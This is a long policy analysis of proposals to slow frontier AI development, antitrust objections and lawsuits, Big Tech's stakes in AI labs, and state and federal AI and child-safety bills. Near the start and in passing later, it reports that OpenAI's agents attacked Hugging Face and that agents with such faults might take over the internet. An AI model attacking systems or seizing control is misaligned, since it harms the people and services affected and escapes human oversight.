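On September 4, the chief sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called on the AI companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). But if the companies do cooperate, state legislators can't protect them from federal antitrust law.

Eight days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that agents with similar faults and greater abilities could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

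Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cheating. Researchers can now study both in existing systems, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Under his proposal, labs would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

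Dario Amodei's plan had three steps. First, labs would give evaluators access much like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do whatever other labs did. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Amodei wanted a narrow antitrust waiver for the second step. Governments only had to permit the labs' safety discussions, not join them, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

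Amodei's essay says coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and this phrase shows why the two movements react so differently. For a safety researcher, it solves the racing problem because no lab loses by being careful, but an antitrust lawyer thinks it sounds like what a cartel offers its members.

Sam Altman agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right". Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a new law. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

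On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic* they claim that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, and they want triple damages and a court order. They say the companies made the agreement openly, and they cite no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to, because the Supreme Court held in *Professional Engineers* that concerns about public safety don't justify an agreement to limit competition.

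The plaintiffs still have to show an agreement. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough to begin such a case, and that plaintiffs must allege facts suggesting the competitors agreed. Lehane's statement is probably the most useful to them, because it describes actual contact between the companies. But labs can work together on testing without agreeing to slow down, and two companies can each hire evaluators without restricting what they sell. The plaintiffs would also have difficulty estimating the value of a better chatbot that was never built.

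The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. If courts accept this argument, a cautious lab might decide it is safer not to ask the government for permission. Two months later, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued the same four companies and Meta for failing to stop.

### Objections from both sides

The Trump administration rejected the idea too. According to Grech's *Dario Is Right* (2026), the president first said that slowing down would help China, then on 14 September called the premise of the pacing proposals a "sick conspiracy". The administration also called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). In business, a moat is anything that protects a company from competitors.

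A slowdown alone would be a strange way for the leading labs to shut out competitors, because labs outside the agreement could catch up. The accusation that they want to do so makes more sense if they also write standards that newcomers must meet. Law360 describes the companies as seeking a broad antitrust exemption, whereas Amodei publicly asked for a narrow one. The Schiff-Banks bill could fit either description, because it permits a narrow set of purposes but covers nearly every stage of making and selling AI.

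In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf, an academic critic of the technology industry, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and calls the present contest a recipe for the worst outcomes. But he notes that Anthropic is winning that contest and preparing to go public. Even if Amodei is sincere, he is asking for a slowdown when it might preserve his company's lead. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all.

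Zephyr Teachout, a law professor and leading anti-monopoly writer, argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that AI companies want to escape ordinary law through an antitrust exemption, a special regulator and a ban on state rules. She says the threat of lawsuits already stops companies from building dangerous products, partly because investors won't fund products that could bankrupt them. She also wants enforcement to stay divided among many parties, including state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, so that no company can escape it by capturing one federal agency.

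Teachout also fears that colluding labs would weaken liability. For example, a lab that causes an accident could tell a jury that it took the same precautions as every other leading company. That defense would be more persuasive if the companies had agreed on those precautions beforehand.

Her confidence in investors is less convincing. AI executives have warned about catastrophe for years, and investors have given them billions of dollars anyway. An investor can lose only what it put in, even if a catastrophe would harm everyone. Liability also does little to stop a race if each lab believes that slowing down would let a less careful competitor win.

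Hanley and Rao took a more practical approach in October. They dismissed the request for an exemption, but they also set out a way to structure safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". They object to giving the labs legal immunity but leave room for conversations about safety.

The conservative columnist Ann Coulter objects to both the exemption and regulation. In *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!*, Coulter (2026) says that regulation protects incumbents, an argument she credits to the economist George Stigler. She cites US airlines, which warned that competition would make flying unsafe. After deregulation in 1978, fares and fatal crashes both fell.

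The airline example supports Coulter's suspicion of an agreement among companies, but not her case against safety rules. After Congress ended federal control of fares and routes, the Federal Aviation Administration continued to certify aircraft and set safety rules, so passengers got both competition and strict safety regulation.

The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes a shorter version of the conservative objection, demanding that the labs stop pretending they need antitrust law suspended so they can "form a cartel". Teachout would probably agree, although she wants much more AI regulation than Coulter does.

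Antitrust specialists were nearly as sceptical. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its panel of experts whether competing labs need special protection to slow down for safety. Most rejected a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One said industries have long used safety to disguise anticompetitive standards. Another thought the agencies should not try to weigh lost competition against safety, because the Supreme Court's *Professional Engineers* decision may forbid it and they lack the expertise.

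The panel is useful for its arguments but is weak evidence of what the profession thinks. The Chamber did not name the respondents or say how many there were. It also offered them two prepared positions, one of which combined exemptions with guidance, so people who wanted guidance alone had to explain their position. But scepticism about an exemption extends well beyond the anti-monopoly movement.

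### Guidance, supervised talks or a law

The quickest remedy is guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC. In December 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and on 23 February 2026 they asked for comments on new ones, according to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. In new guidelines, the agencies could confirm that labs may test one another's models and share reports of accidents. A group of labs could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it would challenge a specific plan.

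In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust enforcement may have kept unreleased models out of the exercise. Guidance from American regulators could ease that fear, but it wouldn't make a pause legally safe, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. It also wouldn't bind European regulators. Constantin notes that the European Commission stopped granting individual antitrust exemptions in 2004, and that the only informal protection it has since written for standards agreed among competitors covers sustainability. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

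A government-run process would give more protection. The Defense Production Act lets federal agencies sponsor agreements among competitors for certain national needs. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to let medical suppliers coordinate during the Covid pandemic, under government supervision. For AI, officials could run the meetings, keep records, and approve a pause only for a stated danger and a limited time.

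Felstead proposes something similar through an existing law on joint research. The law guarantees that courts will judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and it can limit plaintiffs to recovering their actual losses. It currently excludes agreements that restrict output, but Congress could make an exception for pauses tied to specific dangers, with time limits and outside review. Any such process would still depend on the government supervising it. A government that considers AI risk a hoax might neglect the task, while a future one might use its influence to help a favoured company.

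The third option is for Congress to order the slowdown. A lab that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors, and a law also binds companies that would have refused to join an agreement. Labs can lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has held since the 1960s that the Sherman Act generally doesn't bar competitors from jointly asking the government to act. In his November essay, Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would pace frontier development more generally. He still opposes a complete pause.

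Some safety researchers think this is too little. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so the United States probably needs an international agreement. This is a problem for all three remedies because none binds a Chinese lab. Lifland would pause American AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate.

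Both movements could most easily accept a law. Safety advocates would get a limit that no lab can quietly abandon, and anti-monopoly advocates would get a public rule instead of a private agreement. Teachout wants new safety laws added to existing ones. She would probably oppose Amodei's version if it replaced state enforcement or gave a single federal agency too much control. She would be more likely to support a law that left liability rules unchanged and let state attorneys general enforce the limits.

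Congress may take years to pass anything like this. Until then, supervised talks are the more realistic compromise, provided that officials attend, the public can read a summary, and the labs discuss tests and accidents but not prices or release dates. Hanley and Rao are willing to structure such talks, which suggests that at least part of the anti-monopoly movement could accept them. The talks would help labs learn from one another's failures, but would not slow any lab down.

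## Do Big Tech's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic give it control?

A lab that wanted to slow down would also have to deal with its investors. Amazon and Google together owned 28 per cent of Anthropic when its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI. All three sell computing power to the labs and develop their own AI models. None of them can outvote the people who run the labs. They have influence mainly because the labs need their computing power and access to their customers, and merger law handles that kind of influence poorly.

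### How the deals work

In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), an FTC staff report, calls this "circular spending." The report also examines Google's deal with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI.

Suppose it costs a cloud company 60 cents to provide a dollar's worth of computing. It invests $4 billion in a lab, gets the $4 billion back as sales, and spends $2.4 billion providing the service. It has paid $2.4 billion for shares that would have cost anyone else $4 billion. If the lab fails, the cloud company still has the data centre. One of the companies noted in an internal document that it could resell the capacity or use it itself. The lab benefits too, because it gets scarce chips it might not have been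 able to afford.

FTC staff found that, besides shares, the investors received confidential financial information and part of the labs' revenue. In at least one deal, the lab had to give the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. In at least one, the lab could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. One cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs.

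Chip suppliers now make similar deals. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent for chips (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic normally owes 9 per cent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter instead of collecting in cash.

### The size of the stakes

The Anthropic figures below come from its final prospectus, as reported in Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. The figures for Microsoft's stake and OpenAI's purchase commitment date from OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, and later funding rounds may have reduced the stake.

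| Investor and lab | Invested | Stake | Value of stake | Computing the lab has promised to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon in Anthropic | About $18 billion | 14.6% | $161 billion | At least $110 billion by April 2036 |
| Google in Anthropic | About $33 billion | 13.4% | $147 billion | At least $121 billion by July 2033 |
| Microsoft in OpenAI | More than $13 billion | About 27% | $135 billion | A further $250 billion |

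Amazon could raise its stake in Anthropic to 23.6 per cent by converting all the notes it received for lending the company money in 2023 and 2024. The notes convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). New investors paid $83 a share. Amazon can't convert the notes while it owns more than 12 per cent of the company, but it can waive that limit.

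Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares at the listing, and Microsoft bought some too. Nvidia's purchase is less than 1 per cent of the company at its valuation of $1.5 trillion. Nvidia has far more influence as the main supplier of AI chips than as a shareholder.

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so neither company can elect any of its directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, chooses most of the directors. A company belonging to the seven founders has 50.1 per cent of the shareholder votes on other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors.

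But Anthropic must pay them at least $231 billion over the next decade, whether or not it uses the computing power. It also relies on cloud companies to reach customers. In the first nine months of 2026, about 44 per cent of its revenue came through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Anthropic warns investors that these companies may give computing power to "competitors in which they have invested" and may learn things that help their own products. Companies list almost every risk in a prospectus, partly because shareholders can sue over omissions, so the warning isn't evidence that either has happened.

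### What the FTC found

Lina Khan's FTC began its study in January 2024 by ordering the five companies to hand over information. Its staff studied the deals' terms and how they might affect competition, but did not decide whether the deals were legal.

Staff were mainly concerned that cloud companies might favour their partners when computing power was scarce, that labs might find it hard to change supplier, and that the investors might use confidential information against competitors. There was some evidence for each concern. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. OpenAI was apparently still moving its systems to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after agreeing to. But staff hadn't gathered information from other companies in the market, so they couldn't tell how much harm the deals had done.

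The commissioners published the report on 17 January 2025, three days before Andrew Ferguson replaced Khan as chair. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he supported publication but told readers to skip the section on possible harms or treat it with "tremendous skepticism", because three deals were too few to support broad conclusions. Although he disagreed with Khan about how much the study had shown, he shared her concern that Big Tech companies could control AI developers to weaken potential competitors, and he wanted the FTC to prevent this.

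The FTC took an interest in Anthropic again in October 2026, this time over AI safety. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from the company's executives as it expanded its investigation. Khan returned to the question of ownership when Anthropic listed its shares in November, telling Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

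### Three British inquiries

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) came closer to an answer. British law recognises three levels of control: material influence over a company's policy, the practical ability to decide that policy, and full legal control. The CMA can review a deal when an investor reaches one of these levels or moves to a higher one.

It opened an inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI after the events of November 2023. On the 17th, OpenAI's board, which belonged to a nonprofit and did not answer to investors, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice. Microsoft hired Altman two days later and then offered jobs to all OpenAI employees. Most of them threatened to accept. On the 21st, OpenAI announced that Altman would return with a mostly new board.

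The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concluded that Altman might not have returned to OpenAI without Microsoft's active support, but that Microsoft influenced events and did not drive them. It also found that, as a supplier, Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI. In early 2023, for example, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the project did not go ahead.

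The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in March 2025 that it had no power to review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and the deadline for reviewing that had long passed. The CMA could act only if Microsoft had since become able to decide OpenAI's policy, and it found that Microsoft had not. OpenAI had raised money from other investors, made a deal with Apple, and won the right to buy some of its computing power elsewhere.

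The CMA's head of mergers, Joel Bamford, said the decision to drop the Microsoft-OpenAI probe was not a "clean bill of health", according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*. Critics told the BBC that the decision reflected a changed political environment. But the legal reasoning is consistent with the evidence, and a finding of control became harder to support when Microsoft's exclusive rights were loosened during the inquiry.

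The two inquiries into Anthropic ended sooner. In September 2024 the CMA closed the Amazon case without deciding whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. The deal was too small to review because Anthropic's British sales were below £70 million a year and the two companies together supplied less than a quarter of any relevant British market.

The CMA studied internal documents and concluded in November 2024 that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic, Silicon Republic reported. Google's rights were in a private side letter that the two companies first signed in October 2022. They did not have to report the deal, and the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* shows that officials learned of those rights only in April 2024, while looking into Amazon.

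### The attempt to make Google sell

The strongest attempt to cut one of these ties came from an antitrust case about internet search. In August 2024 an American judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. That November the Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, arguing that Google could use them to control products that might replace its search engine.

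Anthropic told the court that forcing Google to sell its stake would lower Anthropic's value and make it harder for the company to raise money, which would help larger competitors, including Google's own AI business. In March 2025 the Justice Department dropped the demand, saying a sale might have unintended consequences. It asked instead that Google give notice of future AI investments.

Anthropic had an interest in keeping Google as an investor, but its argument was reasonable at the time. The case was about Google's power in search, and hurting a company that made a possible alternative to search would have made little sense as a remedy.

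### Why merger law struggles with minority stakes

Merger law works best when one company buys another in a single deal. These partnerships change constantly, and an investor can gain influence gradually without taking a step large enough to trigger a review. An essay published by the AI Now Institute calls some of the methods "clever lawyering". A company can take a right to profits instead of shares, or hire a start-up's staff without buying the business. In March 2024 Microsoft paid the AI start-up Inflection $650 million in a deal that let it hire two of the founders and other key employees.

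Size tests can also miss deals with young labs, because they mostly measure sales. A young lab may have valuable technology but few customers, as Anthropic did in Britain in 2024. A British law that took effect in January 2025 partly addresses this by letting the CMA review some deals by very large companies even if the other company's sales are small. But the investor must still gain at least material influence over the other company.

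American officials are not limited by a short deadline like the CMA's. In 1957 the Supreme Court held that the chemical company du Pont had broken antitrust law by owning 23 per cent of General Motors, to which it sold paint and fabrics. Du Pont had bought the shares about 40 years earlier. Amazon's position as both supplier to and shareholder in Anthropic looks similar, but du Pont's shares carried votes. The Court also found that the stake had helped du Pont win General Motors' business from other suppliers. That would be hard to prove about Anthropic, which buys computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

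Investors also generally don't have to notify American officials before buying non-voting shares. If officials find out and sue, they have to prove that the deal may substantially reduce competition in an industry whose future nobody can predict. Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, and Frazier, a legal scholar, suggest requiring dominant AI companies to show that an acquisition won't hurt consumers. They also suggest approving some deals on condition that the buyer sells later if the market becomes too concentrated. They offer these as ideas for debate and don't endorse all of them.

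AI Now's essay goes further and proposes treating Big Tech's use of its chips, computing power and data to occupy new markets as a harm in itself. Officials could then act before a monopoly formed, but the rule would also apply to investments that allow a new competitor to exist.

### Would cutting the ties make AI safer?

Many anti-monopoly advocates want governments to undo these partnerships. Safety advocates are divided. Some think a relatively careful lab needs Big Tech's money to keep up with less careful ones, while others think investors push labs to take risks.

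The first group's argument is weaker than it was in 2025. Anthropic's listing raised $81 billion, and Google could now sell its shares gradually on the stock market. Google couldn't sell them quickly without lowering the price, since its stake and Amazon's are together worth almost four times what the listing raised. But a lower share price would not take away Anthropic's access to computing. Losing its computing contracts would hurt Anthropic much more, and a court could order Google to sell its shares without cancelling those contracts.

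The argument also assumes that the careful labs are the ones with Big Tech investors. Microsoft's money helped OpenAI grow, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A general ban on such investments would affect both OpenAI and Anthropic but not DeepMind, which Google owns outright.

A better safety argument for leaving the stakes alone is Barnett's warning that platforms might build more models themselves if regulators blocked these partnerships. FTC staff found that executives at one cloud company saw little sense in paying for their own AI models as well as their partner's. If that company had to sell its stake, it might start its own frontier lab and join the race.

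The evidence that investors weaken safety is mixed. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, Rijo reports, so delaying a model could cost the lab money it was counting on. The targets are blacked out in the published contracts, so outsiders can't tell how hard they are to meet. Anthropic's fixed payments to Amazon and Google for computing add to the pressure not to delay. Spread evenly, they come to about $28 billion a year, or $14 billion over a six-month pause. Anthropic would not waste all of that, because it could use much of the computing power to run models it had already released.

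OpenAI's experience in 2023 is more worrying. Its board, which was free to put the public ahead of investors, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but agreed to reinstate him within four days. The board had accused Altman of not being candid with it, so this was not simply a dispute over safety. But a board that stopped a dangerous project could be forced to back down in the same way. Anthropic's trust can choose most of the company's directors, but it can't prevent Amazon or Google from offering jobs and computing power to employees who disagree with the board.

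Amazon's and Google's stakes did not stop Dario Amodei from publishing an essay that called for a slowdown six weeks before Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. An essay costs investors much less than a real delay, so this is only modest evidence of Anthropic's independence. If Big Tech sold its shares, the new owners would also want a return, but unlike Big Tech, they would not also control the lab's computing power.

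The two movements could agree more easily on changing the contracts than on banning the stakes. They could ask Congress to make labs show regulators the full terms, and to forbid investors from using a lab's confidential information in their own products or withholding money because a lab delayed a model for safety reasons. Computing contracts could also let a lab suspend payments during a pause ordered by a regulator. Cloud companies would probably charge more to accept that risk, and many anti-monopoly advocates would still want the shares sold. But these changes would reduce the investors' influence even if a court never found that they had control.

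## Do child-safety campaigns help or crowd out rules on catastrophic risk?

Changing the contracts between labs and their investors would probably take a new law, and legislators agree about technology most easily when children are at risk. At the end of August 2026, California's legislature passed a bill on children's use of chatbots, 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*.

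AI safety advocates could benefit from enthusiasm for child-safety campaigns. These campaigns attract parents who would not join a group focused on extinction risk, and the resulting laws give officials practice at inspecting AI companies. Once a state has an office that audits what chatbots tell teenagers, legislators could extend its authority to catastrophic risks.

But legislatures have limited time, and child protection may be an easy concession for companies. A lab can limit teenagers' hours on its chatbot without changing how it trains or tests its strongest models. If Congress overrode state AI laws in return, the lab would gain much more than it gave up.

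### California's strict and mild bills

In October 2025 Governor Newsom signed SB 243, which Tech Policy Press called California's first attempt to regulate chatbots. It covers companion chatbots, which are systems that can meet a user's social needs and can include ChatGPT. Companies must tell children that they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and have a procedure for users who mention suicide, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

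AB 1064, from the same session, would have gone much further. It would have stopped companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of having sexually explicit conversations with them. Newsom vetoed it because he thought the prohibition might keep children from using chatbots at all, according to DLA Piper (2025).

Newsom had already made similar choices about catastrophic risk:

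| Subject | Strict bill | Milder bill |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in September 2025 |
| Children and chatbots | AB 1064, vetoed in October 2025 | SB 243, signed in October 2025 |

Children's bills do not seem to have used up California's willingness to regulate AI in 2025. Newsom signed SB 53 that year, although the legislature also considered two prominent children's bills on chatbots in the same session. SB 1047 had failed a year earlier without that competition. A bill's strictness seems to have mattered more than its subject, though this evidence covers only one governor and four bills.

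Encode, the youth-led safety group, supported AB 1064 alongside paediatricians, Tech Oversight California and the Tech Justice Law Project, according to Common Sense Media's *Kids' Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064*. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the bill.

### OpenAI's ballot measure

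Common Sense Media, the child-advocacy group behind AB 1064, then planned to put its rules to California's voters in a ballot measure. OpenAI prepared a rival measure that mostly repeated existing law. Under both measures, whichever received more votes would win, so OpenAI's version could have cancelled the stricter one (CalMatters, 2026).

In January 2026 the two sides merged their proposals. Under the joint measure, companies would have had to use technology to identify children, stop chatbots from simulating romance with them, and end advertising aimed at them, according to Common Sense Media (2026).

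Other groups thought Common Sense Media had conceded too much. When OpenAI decided in February not to go ahead with the measure, Encode and the children's group Fairplay welcomed the decision in a joint statement, saying that industry should not be "writing its own rules" on protecting children (Fairplay, 2026). In March, more than two dozen organisations, including Encode and the Center for Humane Technology, asked OpenAI to dissolve its ballot committee too, Decrypt reported. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that also signed, objected that the measure's protections were too narrow and that it limited families' ability to sue. Because the measure would have amended the state constitution, legislators would normally have needed another public vote to fix those faults.

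The measure was about children's chatbots and did not change SB 53. Its main effect on the AI safety movement was to bring Encode and child-safety groups together against a frontier lab. That is some evidence that these campaigns build alliances, but Encode already worked on harms to children, so it needed little persuading to join.

### Adam's Law

The legislature used the abandoned measure as a starting point for SB 1119, which passed in August. Its authors call it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, the California teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI. Companies would have to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. They would also need a system for reporting incidents, and independent auditors would send their findings to the state attorney general.

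AI safety advocates want outside audits of frontier models, but California's legislators removed outside evaluations from SB 53 before passing it. A year later, they approved similar audits of what chatbots say to children. This is the best evidence so far that a child-safety campaign can win a legal tool that a campaign about catastrophic risk could not.

The tool would need a lot of work before it could help with catastrophic risk. An auditor who can tell whether a chatbot flatters lonely teenagers may know nothing about pathogens. The bill also covers only chatbots that companies make available to users, so it wouldn't have applied to the experimental agents that attacked Hugging Face.

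AI companies had some success in softening these rules. Three days before the vote, legislators narrowed the situations in which families could sue, according to Politico reporting cited in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*. Altman had tried to speak to Newsom the week before, but nobody has shown that he caused the change. OpenAI endorsed the bill shortly before it passed. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes technology companies trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products.

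Encode consistently supported SB 1119 while urging legislators to strengthen it. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego opposed the spring version, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, and by July would support the bill only if it was amended. Child-safety groups disagree about which compromises are worth making, so an AI safety group that wants them as allies has to choose among them.

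### The White House offer

In December 2025, President Trump ordered his advisers to recommend a federal law that would override state AI laws in conflict with his policy, but told them not to propose overriding state child-safety laws. In March 2026, the White House released a framework as a template for Congress that combined child protection with preemption of state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wrote a competing version with strict safeguards for children, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

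By June the offer was more specific. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) cites an Axios report that the White House was negotiating with senators to block state AI regulation for three years. In return, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, age-verification rules, and the NO FAKES Act, which covers unauthorised digital replicas of people. Blackburn was leading work on the text.

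None of those bills addresses catastrophic risk. A package like this could have suspended SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act without replacing them, which is the trade that safety advocates fear.

Some of the families such a deal was meant to satisfy didn't want to bargain. In July ParentsSOS, a group of parents who have lost children to online harms, asked senators to advance the Kids Online Safety Act unchanged, including its protections for state laws. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also describes a dispute over a bill named after James Woods, a 17-year-old who killed himself after someone blackmailed him on Instagram. The White House had backed the bill as part of a deal that let Meta and Google send junior executives to a Senate hearing in place of their chief executives. Woods's parents said the bill was "never intended to become a political bargaining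 chip".

Congress can also protect children without this kind of trade. In 2026 the House passed the KIDS Act, which covers AI chatbots as well as social media and games. It leaves rules on catastrophic risk unchanged. Representative Ted Lieu told Politico that its preemption was a floor, so states could still pass stricter rules. Critics objected that the House had left out the duty of care found in the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act.

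The same is true of the GUARD Act, which would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to check users' ages. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, a month after their bill on testing advanced AI for catastrophic risks. They were still pressing for the testing bill a year later.

### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that offered rules on catastrophic risk in exchange for preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the main duties, which would fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue:

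- They would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
- A licensed auditor would check twice a year whether they were following the rules and whether their plans were adequate.
- They would report safety incidents within 15 days and imminent risks within 24 hours.
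- Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said this would "federalize" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) explains what safety advocates would have gained from the draft. An Illinois law, not yet in force when Bullock wrote, requires audits. But the AI company pays the auditor and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules, so auditors may compete to be lenient. Under the draft, federal officials could license auditors, regulate their conflicts of interest and set minimum standards for the companies' plans. Even so, a company might be able to ignore an auditor's advice.

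Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI risk, still thought the draft would do more harm than good because of its preemption clause. The clause uses the phrase "specifically regulating", which appears in no earlier preemption law, so courts would have little to guide them. The draft exempts rules on how companies deploy AI, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that California's existing chatbot laws would survive. But the draft counts evaluating a model before deployment as part of its development. A company could argue that the risk assessments in Adam's Law therefore count as development, although a court might answer that a chatbot is a product, not a model.

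Accountability groups criticized the draft. Issue One, which campaigns for political reform, said it would stop states from legislating on children's online safety. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said it traded away child-safety, civil-rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return". But the draft did include audits and incident reports that AI safety advocates had wanted for years. The two movements will find it hard to stay allied if each regards the other's gains as worthless.

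The heads of two unions representing teachers and flight attendants gave the draft a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the AI industry. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen doubted that the government had enough staff to enforce it. The technology trade group NetChoice liked the draft overall but objected to the audits. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative, called preemption a "non-starter".

AI safety groups had the most to gain from the draft, but they also opposed its preemption clause. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Trahan's home state, and its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said state laws already did far more on child safety and consumer protection than it would.

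Safety groups also had their own reasons to object, since preemption would have stopped states from passing tougher rules on frontier models. But they turned down much of what they had asked for, and Steinhauser publicly cited laws protecting children as a reason. This gives child-safety groups some grounds to trust them in the next negotiation.

Bullock proposes, as a compromise, that Congress override only the state laws that its own rules would directly replace. He thinks most of the AI safety community, and perhaps child-safety advocates, would then support the bill or stay neutral. In July the sponsors introduced a revised version called the FRONTIER Act. ARI's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* acknowledges that the revision addressed some critical concerns but still objects to the preemption clause.

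By September senators were discussing a higher price. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, while overriding state laws. The main proposals now differ widely in what they offer for preemption:

| Proposal | What Congress would add | Effect on state AI laws |
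|---|---|---|
| White House offer, June 2026 | Child-safety, age-verification and digital-replica laws | Blocked for three years |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Audits, safety plans and incident reports for frontier labs | Laws on AI development blocked for three years |
| KIDS Act, passed by the House | Protections for children online | States may go further |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | A duty of care and power to block unsafe models | Overridden |

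A duty of care is also central to the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act. Senators may have borrowed the idea from the children's campaign, but it is much older than either bill, so the shared wording is weak evidence that they did.

### Bill counts and polls

State legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). By then only California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on catastrophic risk. Most bills never become law, so the gap between legislation on the two issues is smaller than it looks.

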